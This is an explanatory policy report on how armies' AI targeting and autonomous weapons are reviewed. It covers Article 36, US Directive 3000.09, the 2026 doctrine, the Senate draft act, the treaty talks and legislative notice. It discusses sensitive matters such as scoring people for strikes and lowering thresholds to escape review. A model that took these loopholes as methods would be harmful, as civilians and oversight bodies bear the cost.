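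Planting false targets would be a better check. Airports test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays they inspect. An army could put files on known clinics and schools into an officer's queue, with a lock that prevents any attack on them, and count how many he approves. If he approves eight out of ten, a reviewer has little reason to trust his approvals of real files.

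## What military rules and treaty talks require

The law on attacks does not require armies to keep full decision records or to test officers by adding files on known clinics to their queues, so armies that do either mostly do so by choice. Other rules require someone to examine a weapon or how an army uses it, and governments drafted several more in 2026. Most of these rules concern general settings rather than single attacks, and some are not yet binding.

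| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom? | What somebody has to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Yes | States that have ratified the protocol | New weapons and methods, before use |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, unless the Pentagon waives or rewrites it | US armed forces | Design and intended use of autonomous weapons |
| US defence act for 2026 | Yes | The Pentagon | Performance of widely used AI systems, by 2028 |
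| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Yes, with room for exceptions | US commanders | Single attacks, for now |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Yes | The Pentagon | Neither settings nor attacks |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act | Not law | Would bind the Pentagon | General settings; it would also preserve records of single attacks |
| International instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | States that accept it | Undecided |
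| Notice to legislatures | No, an academic proposal | Any state that adopts it | Decisions to deploy a system |

### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty is also customary law. The US military reviews new weapons anyway, under its own policy.

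In a weapon review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military objective. They judge it by its expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. According to Malik and colleagues, no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

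A system such as Lavender could fall outside Article 36 because it isn't obviously a weapon. It scores people, officers approve the strikes, and the bombs have had their own review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) classes Lavender as a tool for "insight", one that draws inferences from data, and treats autonomous weapons separately. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and bombing people mainly because software gave them a high score could well be a new method. A government can avoid the question by calling the software an intelligence database, which is how the IDF describes Lavender.

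Such a system could also pass a weapon review. Suppose its developers submit it with a strict threshold and a procedure that requires analysts to spend several hours on each flagged person before anyone proposes an attack. The law doesn't forbid using a score to decide whom to investigate, so the lawyers approve it. Two years later the army lowers the threshold and lets officers approve a name in 20 seconds. Unless the lawyers made their approval conditional on the threshold and the checking time, the army may see no reason to consult them again. A weapon review can therefore cover settings, but only if the reviewers write limits into their approval and the army treats any change beyond those limits as a new method.

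Human Rights Watch argues that legal reviews lack adequate information when armies adopt AI faster than they can test it. Engineers find it hard to verify a learned model with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified, so they rely mainly on simulations and trials. These give only partial evidence of how the model will behave. Human Rights Watch also rejects fielding a system early and withdrawing it if it fails, because that would test it on real people. An army could reply that nobody tested its old methods so thoroughly either, and that waiting may mean keeping a worse method. That argument would justify running new software alongside the old method for a few months, but not basing attacks on the software in the meantime.

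To speed up some of its reviews, the Pentagon issued a memorandum on weapons against drones that told lawyers to finish generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must document their reasons, but the announcement mentions no such duty for those who approve one. Ten days may be enough to review a device that jams drones over an American base, but it would be too short for software that scores people, because a field trial alone could take a week and the lawyers would still have to study the labels and the threshold.

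### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that three senior officials normally must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

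The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite the rules it has to follow. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon must also brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress cannot refuse a waiver under these requirements, although it could pass a law or withhold money.

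The directive requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says this doesn't require manual control. It can be enough for a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which then operates by itself. The commander in the farm-road example would probably have met this standard, although nobody looked at the family's lorry before the aircraft hit it. The directive therefore requires a review of an autonomous weapon's design and intended use, but not of each attack.

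"Appropriate" is vague partly for a good reason, which is that different weapons need different amounts of supervision. A ship's anti-missile gun needs less than an aircraft that hunts lorries, so a single fixed requirement would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the aircraft. But the word gives a reviewer hardly any standard to judge by. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but also needs a definition before anyone can tell whether it has been breached.

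The directive covers weapons, so the approvals it requires probably don't apply to software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. The defence act for 2026 partly fills this gap. It gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven should qualify easily, but a scoring tool that 300 analysts use to list thousands of people would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

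### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

Doctrine sets out how staff propose, check and approve targets, so it does more than the directive to ensure that individual attacks are reviewed. US commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The new edition's chapter on the future of targeting says that humans initiate actions in current systems. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

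An autonomous weapon would still need approval under Directive 3000.09, since the chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But the Patriot's automatic mode could already engage targets by itself in 2003, so the assurance must depend on a narrow meaning of "AI".

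Replacing approval with monitoring would allow attacks to go ahead without review. Suppose a system proposes an attack every two minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one, so she can check only one in five. The other four must wait if each attack needs her approval, but if she only monitors, they go ahead unless she notices something wrong. Her commander can still truthfully report that a human was monitoring the system.

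The doctrine expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a method that creates time pressure and then use that pressure to excuse poor checks, since the law requires every feasible precaution. This argument seems right when the attacker sets the pace, as the United States did on the day it struck the school in Minab. It is less convincing when the enemy sets the pace by launching missiles, because a slower defence might lead to more deaths.

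More automation could also improve the checks. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to examine. This review would take seconds for each attack, and it might have caught the error in military databases that listed a school as a base.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a revised directive by early December. If it revised the directive without announcing it, Congress should have received a briefing within 30 days.

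On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The office in charge is to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In January, Hegseth had written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new directive might therefore loosen the approvals, but it could also define "appropriate" for the first time.

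### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, which would turn the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer rewrite it on its own. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing them. The draft also partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and switch to manual control. The Pentagon would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic".

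The duty to keep records is probably the most valuable part for a reviewer, but its effect depends on what "logic" means. If a written rule selected the target, the record can include that rule, but if a learned model did, nobody may be able to state its logic. The most useful substitute would then be a record complete enough for an engineer to replay the decision. A supplier might instead store a language model's explanation of the choice, which could satisfy the wording of the law but give a reviewer very little information. The final act or the Pentagon's regulations would have to prohibit this. A duty to keep records also doesn't oblige anyone to show them to a court or a family.

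The draft would also create an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could reveal faults that no single unit would recognise. If ten units each report that a drone once turned towards a lorry full of pipes, an analyst who reads all ten reports can see the pattern. A commander who was warned about it would find it harder to claim later that he could not have known. But units may not report near misses if they expect punishment, and they cannot report mistakes they have not noticed.

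The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This would help with the worst weakness of test results, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would stop the military from using AI to monitor, profile or target people inside the United States, and ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This last ban uses the same vague phrase as the directive, so what it forbids would depend entirely on the new supervision requirements.

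None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate's July vote to open debate on the bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version that month, 216 to 212. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

If Congress doesn't pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The next Congress might still pass the rules on autonomous weapons, because they largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

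### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on "elements" of a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would bind the states that accept it. The elements are a basis for drafting, and no army has to follow them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called on the November review conference to open one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate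 others.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. Anews reports that the decision gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Such resolutions express a political position and do not oblige states to agree to a treaty.

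The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Both bans would make review easier. A commander can't sensibly approve a search area and a time limit for a weapon if nobody can predict what it will do there. Weapons that target people are harder to test, because testers often can't establish who belongs to an armed group. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots calls for similar bans.

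The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, and there are serious arguments for this view. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, and an army that ignores them would probably ignore new ones. A treaty might also ban a kind of weapon that later turns out to hit fewer civilians than a frightened gunner. States that depend on such weapons against a stronger neighbour would suffer most if the neighbour refused to join.

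Supporters of a new treaty can point to blinding lasers. General rules already applied to them, but states still chose to agree on a specific ban, which is easier to check than a general duty of care. Existing law is also much clearer about what a commander must establish before an attack than about how anyone can check afterwards that the commander did so. It doesn't specify which records of a software-assisted attack to keep, who may see them, or when a change to the software's threshold needs a new legal opinion. A treaty could settle these points, but one that only committed states to "human control" would not.

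Even a strong protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover systems like Lavender, because a person formally approves each attack. In a proposal for informal UN talks on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch therefore called for a separate, immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had rules requiring, among other things, predictability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch also complains that the declarations states have signed so far describe "responsible" use in such general terms that they may obscure states' existing duties.

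The moratorium would stop armies from attacking people because of a score, a practice that is hard to defend. It might also endanger civilians by stopping an army from using software that reliably tells ambulances from troop carriers. The explainability requirement is hard to meet for most learned models, and armies might satisfy it with explanations that don't match how the model works. Traceability, which requires records of data, versions and approvals, is easier to achieve and would help a reviewer more.

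### Notice to legislatures

A state could also have its own parliament oversee these decisions without waiting for a treaty. In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed proportionality and that responsibility for the operation was established. The committee, which would already have access to secret material, could question the assessors in closed session and would then publish a redacted summary.

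The questioning is meant to stop governments from sending empty forms. Officials can write "proportionality assessed" in a minute, but would find it harder to invent consistent answers about which factors they weighed. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly, and that legislators tend to avoid oversight that takes this much work.

They also found that most committees couldn't lawfully receive the notice. They compared bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany and India, and concluded that only the American intelligence committees might be able to receive it today, and only for operations under intelligence law. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, past, current or planned. Britain's may examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. The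 laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude current operations, apparently because governments accepted oversight on that condition.

To check their reading of the laws, Malik and colleagues had three instances of a large language model classify the same six bodies. All three also classified only the American committees as clearly qualifying. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers would be. The quoted Australian and British provisions are stronger evidence.

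Malik and colleagues suggest amending these laws to follow Canada's, which let a minister block a review of a current operation if the review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation. They would also add a duty to notify the committee at the start. The authorisation itself has to trigger this duty, because otherwise a government could avoid it by never completing the internal findings that the notice is supposed to confirm.

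American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers attempts to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, it requires only a briefing every three months.

The proposal concerns cyber weapons, but it could work for targeting software. A notice for each attack would overwhelm a committee during a large campaign, but a notice for each deployment would mean only a few documents a year, each stating the threshold, casualty allowance and area of use. The notices would also have to cover later changes, or a government could report a strict threshold and lower it days later without telling the committee.
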